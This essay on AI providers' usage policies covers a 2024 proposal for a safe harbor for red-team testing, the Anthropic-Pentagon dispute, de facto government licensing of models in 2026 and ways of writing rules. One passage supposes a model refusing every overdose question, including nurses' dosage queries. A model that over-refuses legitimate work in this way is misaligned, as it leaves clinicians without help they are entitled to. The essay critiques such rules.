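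Terms written to stop misuse can also deter people who look for faults. In March 2024, Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that AI companies' terms discouraged good-faith outside testing. A researcher testing whether a chatbot will explain how to make a poison has to ask it, and that request looks like misuse in the company's monitoring. Researchers feared being sued or losing their accounts, and some had lost accounts.

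Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would promise not to sue people who tested its models in good faith and responsibly disclosed what they found. Under a technical safe harbor, it would not suspend their accounts, and universities or other independent bodies could vet researchers so that the company didn't choose who evaluated it. More than a hundred people signed an open letter in support. Longpre and colleagues showed that the terms allowed companies to punish good-faith testing and that some researchers were afraid, but they could not count the studies that researchers never started.

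Companies have since made exceptions, mostly for people they select. Anthropic and OpenAI have paid outside testers to find ways past their safeguards, through programmes that require an invitation or an application. Anthropic also lists a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program, in which approved customers can work with adjusted safeguards. But it still forbids anyone to bypass its safeguards without prior authorisation, and OpenAI's usage policies ban "unsolicited safety testing", as they already did in October 2025. So the terms became more specific after 2024, and they excluded uninvited testers more explicitly.

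The companies' reason is that anyone trying to extract a weapon recipe can claim to be a researcher, and a transcript rarely disproves it. Independent vetting would address most of that concern, but someone would have to pay for it.

### Two exceptions the Pentagon refused

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic agreed to most military uses but asked for assurances on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused any restriction and on 27 February 2026 designated the company a supply-chain risk, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), an automated log of changes in companies' terms. The Al Habtoor Research Centre says the designation bars defence contractors from using Anthropic's technology.

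Both positions rest on reasonable arguments about rules and standards. "Any lawful purpose" leaves the limits to Congress, the courts and the military's own lawyers, who, unlike a software supplier, answer to voters. A contractual ban may also be less exact than it looks, because officers would have to decide, possibly during a battle, whether a drone that picks its own route but not its target is fully autonomous.

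Anthropic replied that the law has not caught up with AI. American agencies can buy records of people's movements and browsing without a warrant. Human analysts could not read enough of these records to watch a whole city, but a model could, and a rule requiring only that uses be lawful would not prevent it. Anthropic also argued that current models are too unreliable to choose weapons targets on their own, and a provider knows more than its customer about how reliable its models are.

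In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld another, made under a different law, by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm HSF Kramer.

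That reasoning applies to much more than Anthropic's two exceptions. Every company that hosts its own model can update, restrict or switch it off, whatever its usage policy contains. The designation also affected deployers who had broken no rule. A defence contractor that used Claude only to sort invoices still had to look for another supplier. OpenAI now requires customers to get its approval for national security and law enforcement uses, and applies published principles on mass domestic surveillance and human judgement over the use of force. Anthropic can also tailor its restrictions for particular government customers. Both companies set the exact terms in contracts that other customers may never see.

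### A licence nobody can read

In the summer of 2026, the US government also began to decide when deployers could have a model at all. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on frontier AI. Reddy explains in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the order told national security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and then a framework under which developers could volunteer unreleased models for assessment. The order stated that it did not require licensing. Just Security, a legal analysis site, found key elements of the process "undefined or inscrutable".

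Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. One was Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a "chaotic" ban on its use by foreigners. The models returned on 1 July. Lee's *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026) recounts that, while they were unavailable, people in the industry wondered whether Anthropic was a special case. They soon learned that it wasn't, because OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that it would first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. OpenAI added that this process should not become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) took the two cases as proof that the voluntary scheme was compulsory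 pre-approval.

The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August and declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. An October analysis in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, also concluded that the administration had in practice created a licensing system, with many of its terms still unknown. The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release details.

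Deployers were harmed because they had no warning. A German hospital that had built its assistant on Fable 5, for example, would have had to test a replacement before trusting it with messages about chest pain when the model disappeared on 12 June. If nurses compared the new model's ratings with their own on 2,000 old messages, at three minutes each, the work would take 100 hours. Two nurses spending half their week on it would need two and a half weeks, so they would have finished just before Fable 5 came back.

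Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing a hacking test would let developers train for it and might help attackers. But the government could publish how long an assessment takes, who decides, whether foreign customers lose access and how a company can object, without revealing the test questions. This matters because, as Kaplow points out about precedent, a decision makes the law more predictable only for people who can read it. Other developers learned little from the approval of GPT-5.6, and deployers learned even less. Axios' *AI+ Government* described the result as case-by-case intervention that creates "major uncertainty" in an industry the White House had promised to leave alone.

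### Bans for grave and recurring harms

A fixed ban suits conduct that is very harmful, that people repeatedly attempt, and that has almost no legitimate uses. Making a pathogen more transmissible is an example, and Anthropic's policy forbids it in nearly those words. Such a ban leaves no room for the rationalising that Mulder and colleagues found under general rules, and customers can understand it without a lawyer. Google's ban on clinical practice is a poor use of a fixed rule because much of what it forbids is useful and could be fairly safe with a nurse's review.

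A ban is likely to block harmless work close to its target. A vaccine laboratory may need to study what makes a virus spread, and the old limits on political content stopped policy researchers as well as propagandists. Verified access for known laboratories reduces the problem, but they have to apply, and the provider decides whether to approve them. Customers may also move to a model with looser terms, so one company's ban protects the public less than a ban shared by all companies.

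AI companies face the same choice when they decide how the model itself should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec, updated in the autumn of 2026, sets limits and a clear chain of command, according to *Noteikti mākslīgā intelekta jaunie noteikumi* (2026), a Latvian news report from nra.lv. The chain of command determines whose instructions the model should follow when OpenAI, a business customer and a user want different things. Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies more on the model's judgement, with a short list of absolute prohibitions. An overbroad rule does more harm here than in a contract. A model that refuses every question about overdoses will refuse nurses at every hospital who ask for the maximum safe dose, and no compliance officer will be there to interpret the rule sensibly.

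### Worked examples for common uses

Thousands of hospitals and banks will ask the same questions about patient messages and loans, so it is worth a provider's time to answer them once, in detail. Anthropic partly does this by naming areas and exclusions. A fuller example would describe a whole arrangement, in which the assistant rates each message, a nurse sees the patient's own words beside the rating, and the hospital checks a random sample of the messages rated not urgent every week.

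Customers may copy such examples as if they were rules, as TheCityUK's cautious members feared, and staff may only go through the motions, as they did with some surgical checklists. Publishing two different arrangements that both pass, and one that looks thorough but fails, would make copying harder and make readers work out why each passes or fails. If the provider also promises never to cut off a customer who follows an example, it should expect customers to do just enough to qualify, as lenders did with qualified mortgages.

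### Individual answers for new uses

A provider doesn't know enough about a use that nobody has tried before to write either a ban or an example. OpenAI once decided case by case for all developers. Its changelog shows that it stopped requiring approval of applications in October 2022 and registration that November, when it switched to monitoring for violations. It gave no reason, but the number of applications was growing quickly, and the approval queue would have grown with it. OpenAI now makes individual decisions only for a few partners and for companies that resell direct access to its models. An earlier Anthropic policy invited businesses to ask whether their use was allowed, but the current one doesn't.

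Individual answers favour customers large enough to get them. A hospital group with an account manager at the provider can ask what a rule means, but a village clinic has to guess from the policy. Each answer also helps only the customer who asked, and it can expire when the product changes, as Upstart discovered. The provider could publish each answer without the customer's name. If an answer takes €2,000 of staff time and spares 50 clinics €1,000 each in legal advice, it saves €48,000 overall. But the provider pays the €2,000 and the clinics keep the savings, which may be why providers rarely publish answers. Stern's work on device makers shows how later applicants benefit from being able to read what happened to the first.

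### Review on a fixed date

Models change so quickly that any detailed rule needs a review date. Anthropic updates its policy every year and gave customers 35 days' notice of the 2026 version. Google's general policy was still dated December 2024 two years later.

A scheduled review can change too little or too much. Staff may renew an outdated clause because they have no time to examine it, especially if few customers complain. Or each review may reopen settled questions, leading customers to put off investment until the next text appears, as some mortgage lenders did while they waited for the bureau's line. Customers also need time to adapt to changes. The German hospital's two and a half weeks of testing would use up more than half of OpenAI's 30 days' notice before anyone had rewritten the nurses' instructions. A provider can relax a rule overnight, but several months' notice would be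 more realistic when it adds a duty for a system used to treat patients.
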